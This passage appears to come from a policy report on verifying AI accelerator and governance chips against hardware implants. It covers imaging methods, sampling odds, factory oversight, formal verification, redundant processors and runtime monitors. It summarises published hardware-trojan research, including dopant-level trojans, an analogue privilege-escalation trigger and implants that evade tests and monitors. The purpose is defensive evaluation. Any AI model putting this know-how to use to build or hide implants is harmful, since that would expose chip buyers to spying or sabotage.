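X-rays can show a chip's inner layers without removing them. An ordinary X-ray machine shows the size of the die and the wires attached to it, but little about the transistors. Researchers image those with ptychography, in which a narrow beam moves across the sample and a computer reconstructs a picture from many overlapping measurements. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, its researchers reached a resolution of 4 nanometres this way at the Swiss Light Source in 2024. That is fine enough for current chips. Generation names no longer match physical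 sizes, and the closest wires in a 4-nanometre-class chip are nearly 30 nanometres apart from centre to centre.

The Swiss Light Source is a synchrotron, a building-sized ring in which circulating electrons give off intense X-rays. Few synchrotrons exist, and many people would handle a chip on its way to one and back. In a 2025 conference paper, Aidukas and Phillips list the ability to image fully intact dies as an advantage of X-rays. However, full three-dimensional imaging usually requires rotating the sample, and a flat chip is too thick when viewed edge-on, so researchers often cut out a small piece. A related method, laminography, keeps the die whole by rotating it at a tilt, and has reached a resolution of about 19 nanometres on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process.

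Researchers still commonly thin chips before imaging them. For the experiment in *BeST* (2026), which tested a new way of reconstructing X-ray images, researchers in Hamburg thinned a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller from the back.

Speed is the larger obstacle. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) reports flat scans at up to 273 square micrometres a second at Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron. A flat scan shows all the layers on top of one another. Separating them took just under three hours for a cube 20 micrometres on a side.

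Laboratory instruments don't require a trip to a synchrotron, but they are slower and show less detail. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026), Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST aimed an electron microscope's beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of a 130-nanometre chip. The platinum gave off X-rays, which passed through the circuit to a detector.

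The researchers imaged a patch of roughly 25 by 10 micrometres at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres in just over 10 hours. Their previous detector would have taken about 240 hours, and they estimate that less than two hours would have been enough for a comparable picture. They had to thin the circuit to six layers first. Commercial X-ray instruments leave more of the sample intact, but most can only resolve features of 300 nanometres or larger.

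Infrared inspection is much cheaper. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and a digital camera can detect some of that light once someone removes its infrared filter. Huang shines infrared light through the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layer, with exposures of several seconds. The chip can stay on its circuit board and still works afterwards. Professional machines that scan the chip with an infrared laser give sharper pictures, but one that inspired Huang's method costs about a million dollars.

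Infrared imaging works only when the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as in many phone chips. The dies in AI accelerators are also mounted face down, so a technician may be able to reach the back after removing the cooling equipment. The images resolve details of about a micrometre. A typical logic gate at 28 nanometres is 0.8 micrometres tall, too small to identify, and one square micrometre of an H100 holds about 100 transistors. Infrared imaging can therefore confirm the number and size of large blocks, such as memories, but could not find an implant of a few gates.

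Inspection can still rule out some useful hiding places. An attacker could add several kilobytes of memory that responds only to a secret sequence of commands, which no practical software test would find. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang shows that an extra memory block would be easy to see on a 22-nanometre chip, because even the smallest block needs bulky circuits to read and write it. Someone with special access to the factory might still squeeze one more row into an existing block. Huang thinks an inspector would probably notice the extra row at 22 nanometres, but isn't sure. That row would hold a few dozen bytes at most, which is enough for a copied encryption key.

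The published speeds give a rough idea of how long one H100 would take, ignoring the extra detail that its smaller features require:

| Method | Published speed | One H100 at that speed | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | 3.5 years | No |
| Synchrotron X-ray, flat scan | 273 µm² a second | 5 weeks | Yes, unless it needs thinning, though intense X-rays can damage transistors |
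| Synchrotron X-ray, three-dimensional | A 20 µm cube in under 3 hours | Almost 700 years | Not if researchers cut out a piece |
| Laboratory X-ray, three-dimensional | 250 µm² in about 10 hours | 3,700 years | No, because of the thinning |
| Infrared, from the back | A few hundred pictures for a chip of about 24 mm² | About a day | Yes |

### Access to the layout

An inspector who has only pictures of a chip cannot easily tell an implant from a circuit the vendor put there on purpose. The inspector could take one chip apart and use it as the reference for the others. This would reveal chips that someone had altered individually, but not an implant present in every chip, including the reference.

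The inspector therefore needs the layout, which vendors have good reasons to keep secret. Publishing an accelerator's layout would save a competitor years of work, and the factory's confidentiality terms may prevent it anyway.

Puschner and colleagues released their images and software, but only reduced versions of the design files. Their comparison relied on each cell's location and type. A vendor could give inspectors a file with that information and leave out most of the wiring, although the inspectors could then check only the cells.

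For a fuller check, the vendor and the importing state could use a neutral laboratory that kept the layout confidential. It might work as follows:

1. The vendor deposits the layout and publishes its hash, so that it cannot later swap the file unnoticed.
2. The laboratory uses software to confirm that the layout implements the published design code. If it skipped this step, an implant already in the layout would match the chip perfectly.
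3. The importing state picks chips from its own deliveries, and the laboratory takes them apart and compares them with the layout.
4. The laboratory tells both sides the location and size of any difference it cannot explain, but releases neither the pictures nor the layout.

Vendors already let governments read source code on similar terms in transparency centres. Chip inspection would require more trust, because an employee who leaked the layout could do the vendor lasting harm, and the importer would have to believe a report whose evidence it could not keep. Observers from both sides could watch the work. The importer could also test the laboratory by giving it a layout with a few deliberate changes, as the red team did, and seeing whether it found them. The vendor would have to help prepare the altered layout, so this would test the laboratory's competence better than its independence.

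### Huang's argument about open hardware

In *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem*, a 2019 retrospective on building an open-source laptop, Huang concludes from the difficulty of inspection that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware". He means that he has no inherent reason to trust either.

His argument starts from open software. Few users have read Linux's 25 million lines of code, but each can compare hashes to confirm that their copy matches the one experts reviewed. They can do this just before running the code, which leaves an attacker little time to tamper with it.

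Hardware has no equivalent of a hash, so even if a vendor published every mask for a processor with a billion transistors, the owner would have no practical way to check a particular chip against them and then use that chip. A laboratory can destroy a similar chip to inspect it, but this doesn't establish for certain what is in the one being used. The laboratory can also examine the actual chip without destroying it, but a courier or customs official could replace the chip on its way back to the owner.

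This objection is sound against the idea that publication is enough, but it goes too far as a comparison between open and closed chips. Readers can find backdoors in a published design, and inspectors can compare the silicon with it. Huang himself writes in his infrared paper that inspection works best on open designs, since nobody outside the vendor knows what to look for in a closed chip. He is also considering a person with one device and private messages to protect, whereas a government that buys thousands of identical chips can destroy some of them to inspect them.

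Huang proposes three principles for hardware that people can check:

- **Keep it simple.** Every extra function makes verification harder, and an automated checking tool needs checking as well.
- **Verify the whole system.** A trustworthy processor is little use if the keyboard or screen has a backdoor.
- **Let the users check and seal the device themselves.** They should create the secret keys after the inspection, so that no earlier owner or supplier has them.

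He first applied them to Betrusted, a design for a small device that handles private messages and passwords. Its keyboard contains only switches and wires, and its black-and-white display has transistors large enough to see with a cheap microscope. For the processor he chose an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after buying it. The user can place the logic at random each time, so a factory that altered a few cells could not know what those cells would later do. The FPGA's own silicon was still closed, and he called using it a compromise.

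In 2019 Huang estimated that a prototype system for inspecting chips without destroying them would cost tens of millions of dollars. His infrared method is far cheaper but shows less detail. To compensate, he suggests adding a self-test that mixes data from the chip's normal operation into a checksum. An implant would need extra circuits to fake the correct checksum, and the more data the test included, the larger those circuits would have to be. He roughly estimates that at 28 nanometres, a few bits of this data would make the circuits large enough to see in infrared. He has not demonstrated this on a sabotaged chip.

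Pre-orders opened in March 2026 for a small circuit board carrying Huang's latest security chip, the Baochip-1x, as he announced in *Our Campaign Has Launched!*. The chip is made on a 22-nanometre process and measures about 4 millimetres on a side, with RISC-V processors and a package that lets infrared light reach the silicon. In *Baochip-1x*, Huang explains that the source for every part that computes on data is public. The closed parts include the internal data bus, the USB connection and the analogue circuits. He argues that these should only carry data unchanged, which testers can check from outside, but he accepts that this cannot rule out a backdoor.

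Huang could afford to make it only because another company, Crossbar, let him add his processors to unused space on its chip. He also describes the certificates that banks and governments require as an obstacle to open designs. Evaluators consider how hard a flaw is to find and exploit, so publishing the source code can lower a chip's score. An exporting state that demanded certified security chips might therefore push vendors towards closed designs.

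A governance processor would suit this approach much better than an accelerator. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometre chip, imaging a die the size of the Baochip-1x would take one electron microscope about 25 days. An importer that wants physical inspection should therefore ask for the governance functions to be on a separate, small chip made with an older process, though it would still have to accept the accelerator largely unchecked.

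### How many chips to inspect

A state that takes chips apart can examine only a sample. Suppose n chips in a large delivery contain an implant, and inspectors choose each chip with probability p. Any one altered chip escapes selection with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one, if inspection always reveals the implant, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

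Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished flexHEG device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices were altered, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. (In a footnote, they give this figure correctly but describe the formula as the chance of catching none.) If an attacker altered only 10, the chance would be about 1 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of those 10, inspectors would have to sample about 26 per cent of all the chips. For an order of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, that would destroy about $780 million worth of hardware.

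The real chance of detection is lower than 63 per cent, partly because Aarne and Petrie would do the most expensive imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If the laboratory imaged one in ten of them, p would be 1 in 10,000 and the chance would fall below 10 per cent. Inspectors can also miss an implant that they photograph. If they recognise it with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. If d is one half, the original 63 per cent falls to 39 per cent. Both formulas assume that each chip gives an independent chance of detection. If every chip contains the same implant and the imaging method cannot show it, a larger sample does not help.

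Sampling is therefore most useful against an implant in a large share of the chips, such as a hidden off switch meant to disable a country's data centres. It protects poorly against a spy who needs only one altered chip in a particular building. The NSA targeted chosen customers in this way when it intercepted network equipment.

Infrared imaging is a partial solution because it leaves the chip intact. An importer could use it to examine every governance processor on arrival, and send a few to be taken apart. For an order of 100,000 processors, sampling one in a thousand would mean taking apart 100. If each were the size of the Baochip-1x, seven electron microscopes could photograph all 100 in about a year.

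### Overseeing the factory

Aarne and Petrie would also put inspectors where the chips are made. The site would have security cameras and a representative from each major bloc of states, and staff would undergo background checks. Where possible, the manufacturing machines would be locked to the agreed design, and an international official would have to authorise any change. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen testing facilities not run by the manufacturer, then be shipped in tamper-evident packaging.

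They would publish these procedures and pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

An attacker would then have to get past several safeguards in turn, which Aarne and Petrie think would be extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. That seems plausible for a production line dedicated to one small, open processor. It seems less plausible for the factories that make AI accelerators, where the same lines serve competing companies, few of which would welcome foreign observers. The safeguards are also less independent than they look if one government can pressure the factory, the testers and the shipping company at once.

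Aarne and Petrie also propose giving each buyer a random selection of chips from the whole production run, so that nobody can steer an altered batch to one customer. Suppose Malaysia buys 1 per cent of a run. Without random assignment, an attacker can alter a single chip and send it to Malaysia, and inspecting one in every thousand chips worldwide has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. With random assignment, the attacker must alter about 300 chips to be 95 per cent sure that at least one reaches Malaysia. The same inspection would then have about a 26 per cent chance of catching at least one of them, and every other customer would have a reason to help look for them.

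This protection ends once a parcel is addressed to Malaysia, so someone could still tamper with the chips in transit. It also requires many countries to buy the same product. Nvidia made the H20 specifically for China, so an attacker in the factory would have known where the chips were going even if they had been mixed up within that production run.

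## Why the absence of an implant cannot be proved

Suppose a Malaysian laboratory obtains the full layout of a governance processor, takes 100 of the chips apart, finds no differences from the layout, and runs every test it can think of on the rest. It can truthfully report that the chips passed those tests and that the images matched the layout at a certain resolution. The importer wants assurance that no input, at any time, will make any delivered chip do something harmful. That is a claim about every possible check, so it does not follow from the checks the laboratory made, however many there were.

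*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states face the same problem whenever they try to verify an agreement. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence and still leave doubt. Some negative claims are provable, if an inspector can search everywhere the thing could be. Huang could rule out an extra memory block, for example, because he knew what one would look like. Nobody can describe an implant that precisely, since it may be any change that someone could exploit.

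Several obstacles are practical. Tests take too long, microscopes are slow, and the most thorough inspection destroys the chip. Better tools may reduce all of these problems. Other obstacles would remain even with perfect tools, because a finite number of tests cannot rule out every implant and the design that inspectors trust may itself contain the flaw.

### Testing for a secret trigger

In functional testing, engineers feed a chip inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. This works well for finding manufacturing faults, because a broken circuit usually gives wrong answers in ordinary use. But an attacker can design an implant to do nothing until it receives one particular value. If that value is 64 bits long, trying all 2⁶⁴ possibilities at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

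Testing a thousand chips in parallel would try every 64-bit value in about seven months. But the attacker can require two such values in a row, which makes 2¹²⁸ combinations, and the same thousand chips would then need about 10 billion billion years. The trigger could also be the passage of time, so a chip might pass every test for a year and fail afterwards.

Testing also has a limit that speed cannot overcome. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in 1956 that for any machine with internal memory and any finite series of tests, some other machine would give exactly the same answers in those tests but behave differently in a later one. To rule out such a machine, the tester needs to know the maximum number of internal states the machine could have. Images of the chip can help because they show roughly how much memory it contains, but even one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states,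 a number with more than 2,400 digits.

Testing still makes the attacker's job harder. Yang, Hicks and colleagues describe a trade-off in their slides for the 2016 conference talk on *A2*. An implant that waits for a rare trigger usually needs extra circuits to recognise it, and inspectors may notice those circuits in images or in the chip's power use. An implant without a trigger can be much smaller, but it is always active, so tests or an analysis of the design may expose it. Researchers have found at least two ways around this trade-off.

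### Alterations that keep the same shape

Chip factories control how a transistor's silicon conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues altered the dopants of a few transistors in the layouts of two security circuits (*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*). This changed how some of the circuits' components behaved, but the wiring and the visible outline of every transistor stayed the same.

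One was a random number generator derived from the design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It should produce 128-bit numbers that nobody can guess. In the altered version that the researchers tested, only 32 bits were unknown to the attacker. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer making a billion guesses a second could try in about four seconds. The numbers would look random to anyone else.

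In an extended version of their paper, Becker and colleagues (2014) explain why the usual checks would miss an altered random number generator. Its output passed NIST's statistical tests for randomness because the generator's last step is strong encryption, which makes even predictable input look random. The altered generator could also pass its built-in self-test, which checks only a 32-bit checksum that some wrong results also produce. Intel had left out the usual factory test connections because an attacker might use them to get at the generator's secrets, which left few other ways to test it.

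The other circuit performed part of an encryption algorithm and was meant to keep its power use from revealing the key. After the alteration it still gave correct answers, but it drew extra power for certain data, and someone who knew about the change could use that to recover the key. The three standard power-analysis attacks the researchers tried worked no better than before. These results came from simulations without electrical noise, so the leak would be harder to exploit on a real chip, and the attacker would also have to get close enough to measure the chip's power use.

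A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that such changes can be seen. They removed the layers of a test chip whose circuits relied on the same principle, stopping at the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors. An electron microscope's beam charges the exposed surface, which makes the contacts look brighter or darker depending on the doping beneath them. The team could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon.

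Photographing the contacts takes up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of wiring, so the dopant problem is largely a practical one, which faster microscopes could reduce. The team had also made its chip for the experiment, whereas an inspector would have to find a handful of altered transistors among millions or billions.

The result applies to changes in the type of dopant and does not show that a microscope would reveal a change in the amount. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to alter the amount so that a chip wears out early. They think this method has limited use because nobody can predict when the chip will fail, and for the same reason it would make a poor remote off switch.

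### A very small analogue trigger

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes an implant that avoids the trade-off in the other way, by being both very small and normally inactive. The University of Michigan team also had a sabotaged processor manufactured. Communications of the ACM reported that the danger of such an attack had been theoretical until then.

Digital circuits treat each signal as a 0 or a 1, so a digital trigger needs a lot of logic to recognise a rare event. The Michigan trigger was an analogue circuit that gradually stored electric charge while an unusual event kept repeating, and lost it when the event stopped. Once it held enough charge, it gave an ordinary program privileges that the processor should have refused. The researchers ran a varied set of normal programs on the chip, and none set off the trigger.

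Functional tests miss this kind of implant because they are very unlikely to repeat the right event often enough. Analysing the design code doesn't help if the factory added the trigger later. Measuring the chip's power use is also unlikely to work. Becker and colleagues report that such measurements typically can't detect implants more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. If that held for an H100, with its 80 billion transistors, an implant of several million transistors, about the size of the entire Caliptra root of trust, could go unnoticed.

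Images should do better, because the extra circuit takes up space that the layout assigns to something else. Puschner's blue team found all 16 cells that looked like additions to its four chips, but none of those cells was analogue. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) proposed putting the detector on the chip, where it can keep working after delivery. But the factory that makes the chip also makes the detector, and Becker and colleagues warn that an attacker can sabotage detection circuits too.

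### A flaw in the reference

Comparing images of a chip with its layout works only if the layout can be trusted. If a dishonest engineer or a supplier of licensed blocks put a flaw into the design, both the layout and the chip contain it, and a perfect match shows only that the factory copied the flaw faithfully. A better microscope cannot remove this limit. For example, comparing Alibaba's C910 processor with its layout would not have exposed its faulty instructions.

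Governments have exploited this weakness in other equipment. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold many of its customers machines with weakened encryption. Customers who took a machine apart and compared it with the company's drawings would have found nothing wrong.

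Even when someone finds a hidden function, its purpose may be unclear. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported that a secret key unlocked undocumented functions in a programmable chip that the American company Microsemi sold for military and other uses. They called this a backdoor. Microsemi replied that the functions belonged to an internal test facility and that it had disabled this facility in every device it shipped.

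Openness helps most with design flaws, because more people can read a published design. Software can also flag circuits that almost never affect a chip's output, such as a trigger waiting to be activated. Reviewers would still have to trust the tools that turn the design into a layout, and those tools could be corrupt in the same way as Thompson's compiler.

Even with a trustworthy design and a flawless comparison, the gap Huang described between the chip in the laboratory and the one in use remains. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so finding no implant in one does not guarantee that the next has none. This limit is mostly practical, and X-ray imaging that leaves chips intact may eventually narrow the gap.

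### What formal verification adds

Formal verification comes closest to a proof of absence. Engineers describe a design mathematically, state a property it should have, and use software to prove that the property holds for every input and internal state. Such a proof can cover every value of a 64-bit trigger without 585 years of testing, just as one can prove that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying every number.

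For a location check, an importer might want a proof that customers' data never affects the message sent to the landmark server. Let x be everything that should affect the message, such as the server's signal and the chip's identity key, let d be the data on the chip, and let m(x, d) be the message. The design has the desired property if

m(x, d) = m(x, d′)

for every x and every pair d and d′. If a hidden trigger made the circuit put even one bit of customer data into the message, some pair would break the equation and the proof would fail.

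Such proofs are possible for small systems but take a lot of work. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the operating-system kernel that Aarne and Petrie recommend as a starting point, announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code did what their specification required. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. The developers assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

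A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of flaws in most modern processors. The processors calculated the right results, but small differences in timing let one program work out another's secrets. A valid proof that the results were right would not have revealed the problem. The equation for the location check has the same weakness, because it covers what the message contains but not when the chip sends it. An implant could therefore leak data by slightly delaying some replies. Engineers could extend the proof to cover timing, but only if they anticipated this kind of leak.

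The proof also describes the design, so it may not hold for the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in the Ibex layout, the published source stayed the same, and so would any proof about that source. Engineers can check an altered layout against the source, provided the factory shows them the layout it used. Changes to dopants are below the model's level of detail, because the model assumes that each gate works correctly.

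An importer gets the most from formal verification by combining it with physical inspection. Proofs can rule out some design flaws that a microscope would never reveal, while images can reveal changes made in the factory. Together they leave much less unchecked, but they still do not cover properties that nobody stated, alterations that the images do not show, or chips that nobody inspected. Proving the most important properties may well be feasible for a governance processor with one or two million gates, but it is not realistic for a whole accelerator.

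### The argument from bounded risk

Most buyers don't ask for proof that a chip has no implant. Banks and hospitals run on processors they have never inspected, and states have signed arms treaties they could not verify with certainty. In 1988 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, said of a treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Harack and colleagues quote him to argue that a system of checks can still be good enough.

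Inspection can lower a buyer's risk even though it never brings it to zero. Suppose an importer thinks there is a probability q that a shipment contains an implant, and that an inspection would reveal it with probability c. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability falls to

q(1 − c)/(1 − qc).

If the estimated risk of an implant is 10 per cent before inspection, an inspection that finds nothing lowers it to about 4 per cent if it had a 63 per cent chance of detecting an implant, and to about 0.6 per cent if it had a 95 per cent chance. If the inspection cannot detect that type of implant at all, the risk stays at 10 per cent, however carefully the laboratory worked.

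The importer is also partly protected because many implants are useless until someone triggers them, and a spying implant must get its data out. If outsiders cannot run programs on the chips, an attack like the one from Michigan is much harder to trigger. The weakened random number generator is a serious exception. It needs no trigger, and the data leaves in the owner's ordinary encrypted traffic, which the attacker only has to intercept. A shutdown implant doesn't have to send any data, and a timer could set it off without an outside signal. Governed chips are also harder to isolate, because a location check requires them to exchange messages with a foreign server.

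Fear of discovery should also restrain the exporter. If a hidden implant is worth G to the exporter and its discovery would cost L, planting it is a bad bet when

cL > (1 − c)G.

If an implant has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, a loss of only about 0.6 times the gain is enough to deter an attacker. For Nvidia, which depends on selling the same chips around the world, the loss could be enormous. But if someone alters a single chip and inspectors have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, the loss has to be about a thousand times the gain. The attacker may also be an intelligence agency that gets the benefit while the vendor bears most of the loss. The CIA continued to own Crypto AG until 2018, even though Iran had arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying and the affair had drawn public attention to claims that its machines were rigged.

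How much risk a state will accept depends largely on what a hidden violation could do. According to Harack and colleagues, the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades.

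By that standard, bounded risk is enough for most commercial uses. A Malaysian company that rents out AI chips can compare the risk of an implant with the risks it already accepts from software flaws, stolen passwords and dishonest employees, which all give attackers an easier way in. It can also limit its losses through insurance and backups. Inspection and a published design would reduce a risk that was probably already small, and the company has no uninspected alternative that is clearly safer.

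Military buyers are in a different position because their likely attackers are foreign states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Fear of discovery also deters an exporter much less in wartime. An implant meant to disable an enemy's computers on the first day of a war would need to work only once, and the exporter would have few sales left to lose.

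The argument also fails when a single altered chip can do most of the damage. Harack and colleagues give the example of a trusted group of AI chips that share unencrypted data, where one compromised device could expose everything the group holds. They conclude that inspecting finished chips cannot guard against this. The same is true of a single computer that holds a country's master signing keys.

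## Designs that need less trust in any one chip

A buyer who can't prove that a chip is free of implants can still limit the damage an implant could do. An implant might leak secrets, falsify results or stop the chip. Engineers have proposed several designs that make leaks or false results harder to cause, though some also make it easier to cause a shutdown.

### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that every device contain both. In one version, both processors receive the same data, and each works out what the device may send or run. A comparison circuit lets the result through only if the two answers match; otherwise, the device locks down.

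If the American processor has an implant that hides a stolen encryption key in a location message, the Chinese processor will produce the message without the key. The two versions won't match, so the device won't send the message. A spy would need an implant with the same effect in both processors. Malaysia could therefore rely on the pair without trusting either bloc, provided the blocs did not collude. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to collude, but one could infiltrate the other's factory. The comparison would also miss a mistake in the shared specification, because it would affect both processors.

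The comparison circuit can be simple enough that an importer could realistically inspect all of it. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes 64 gates that each check one pair of bits, and 63 more to combine the results. An H100 exchanges 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. Comparing all of that data, at a billion comparisons a second, would take about 14,400 gates, less than 1 per cent of the number in Caliptra. The circuit would also need memory to hold one answer until the other arrived.

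Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure that protects this circuit. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting two enclosures, each built by a different bloc, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Every extra layer would also have to let out the accelerator's heat. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of connecting the processors to later work.

They illustrate the cost with a rise in security overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price. For an order of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, security spending would rise from $150 million to $300 million. The figures are an example of what buyers might tolerate. The device's actual cost is unknown because nobody has built it.

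For an importer who fears remote shutdown, the lock-down rule is a bigger drawback than the price. Either bloc can stop the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Suppose each processor independently has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden implant. The chance that both do, and could leak data together, is 0.25 per cent. But the chance that at least one does, and could stop the device, is almost 10 per cent, about twice the risk with a single processor.

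With a third processor, the device could follow any two that agreed, so no bloc acting alone could stop it or send a false message. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two processors contained implants would be about 0.7 per cent. Aircraft designers have long used this kind of voting to guard against faults in flight computers. For AI chips, it would require a third bloc that could make its own processor and did not side with either of the others.

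### Splitting a key among many chips

Matching outputs doesn't work for random numbers, because two honest processors will choose different ones. If one processor chose for both, an implant in it could make the choice predictable. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, describe a way round this for encryption keys. They built a circuit board with 120 commercial security chips, in which a group of chips creates a key together:

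1. Each chip i picks a random secret xᵢ and calculates a public value Yᵢ = xᵢG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody can feasibly work back from Yᵢ to xᵢ.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public value.
3. Once all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal the values and check them against the hashes.
4. They add the values to get the group's public key. The matching private key is the sum of all the secrets, which no single chip ever holds.

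Without the hashes, a dishonest chip could receive the other values first and then choose its own to cancel them out, producing a public key whose private key it already held.

If even one chip in the group chooses its secret properly, an attacker cannot predict the whole key. The group could therefore tolerate a sabotaged random number generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed. If each of k chips is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, the key is safe with probability

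1 − pᵏ.

If three chips each have an independent 10 per cent risk of being compromised, the key has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe. But chips from one factory may all contain the same implant, so Mavroudis and colleagues recommend separate supply chains. They report an overhead of less than 1 per cent for signing and decryption.

Splitting a key among several chips would suit the identity key that signs a location message. The importer could supply one chip and the exporter another. Neither could then copy the whole key or sign without the other, which would reassure both. The same approach could protect the keys that sign firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a designer's usual control over updates is a risk when other states don't trust the designer, and concludes that those states need a secure way to revoke the designer's keys.

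The method covers key generation, decryption and signing but not general computing, so it can't protect a model's weights while an accelerator uses them. A chip can also block its group from signing by not taking part. The board's operator could keep a second group ready, since the design includes a way to pass a key between groups.

### A monitor built by the importer

China already has a commercial product in which Chinese circuits monitor an American processor. Montage Technology, a Shanghai chip company, buys x86 processor cores from Intel and sells them under the name Jintide, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Montage and Tsinghua University reached the deal with Intel in 2016, according to Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security*. The latest chips came out in August 2025 and have up to 86 cores, and Tom's Hardware expects them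 to go to Chinese government, health-care and financial users. The product line earned 220 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about 7 per cent of Montage's revenue, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Jintide*, start from the premise that nobody can prove a chip secure, and propose checking its behaviour while it runs. In the version they presented, the package held an Intel Xeon processor and two extra chips. One recorded traffic between the Xeon and devices such as network cards, and the other analysed the records. More recording circuits sat on the memory modules. A check has four steps:

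1. The monitor saves the contents of the Xeon's documented registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on.
2. For at least 100 microseconds, it records everything the Xeon reads from or writes to memory and other devices.
3. It saves the registers again.
4. It replays the same instructions according to the published x86 rules and compares the results. It ignores harmless differences, such as an extra read from memory, and reports suspicious ones, such as a wrong value written there.

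In one example, a Trojan makes the processor save an encryption key in an undocumented register and later pass it to the attacker's program. The x86 rules don't include this register, so the program gets a different result in the replay and the monitor reports a mismatch. Liu and colleagues also describe extra rules for detecting Spectre, but concede that no set of rules can detect every attack.

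Checking slows the processor down, so the monitor takes only occasional samples. One sample every 10 seconds reduced performance by about 1 per cent and gave a single machine a 0.002 per cent chance of detecting an attack. One every second cost about 8 per cent and raised the chance to 0.02 per cent. Liu and colleagues reach 99.8 per cent by assuming 300,000 machines at the slower rate, since

1 − (1 − 0.00002)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998.

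The odds of detection are calculated the same way as when taking apart a sample of chips, and this method has the same weakness against a spy who targets one machine. The monitor gets a new chance to catch a constantly misbehaving implant with every sample, but will almost certainly miss one that acts once, briefly.

Some implants would escape detection no matter how often the monitor took samples. A replay can't show that a random number is wrong, because any value is allowed. It also can't detect a key that leaks through the processor's power use. Becker and colleagues designed implants of both kinds.

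Buyers must also trust the monitor. TSMC made both extra chips, so a Chinese buyer in 2019 was relying on a factory in Taiwan. The chips can read the Xeon's data, which makes them an attractive place for an implant. A buyer outside China would have to trust Montage as well as Intel.

The two chips together were rated at 55 watts, compared with 95 to 150 for the Xeon. Server makers also need Montage Technology's memory modules to get the security features, according to TechRadar's *Chinese CPU developer reveals new semi-custom Xeon ‘Cascade Lake’ processor*. Montage now says the processors have "PrC (Pre-Check) or DSC (Dynamic Security Check)" features, so a buyer who wants checks during operation would need to ask which one a particular model has.

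With Jintide, an American vendor let a foreign company put a monitor beside the vendor's processor. Doing the same for an AI accelerator would be much harder. An H100 can move about 335 megabytes to or from memory in 100 microseconds, while Jintide's recording chip could hold a little over 60. An importer also can't add recording circuits to the H100's memory, because it is inside the chip's package. And Nvidia doesn't publish a full specification of the accelerator's native instructions, so an importer would lack a complete set of rules for replaying the recorded work.

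A governance processor that only checks location would be a better candidate. It handles so little data that an importer's monitor could record all its traffic and replay every message.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Monitoring by replay means doing the work again, but checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than calculating it. A state with an old but trusted factory might therefore be able to use a chip made there to check a faster chip that it doesn't trust. *Verifiable ASICs* (Walfish, 2016), a talk on work with Riad Wahby and others, explains how this could work for ASICs, which are chips designed for one particular job.

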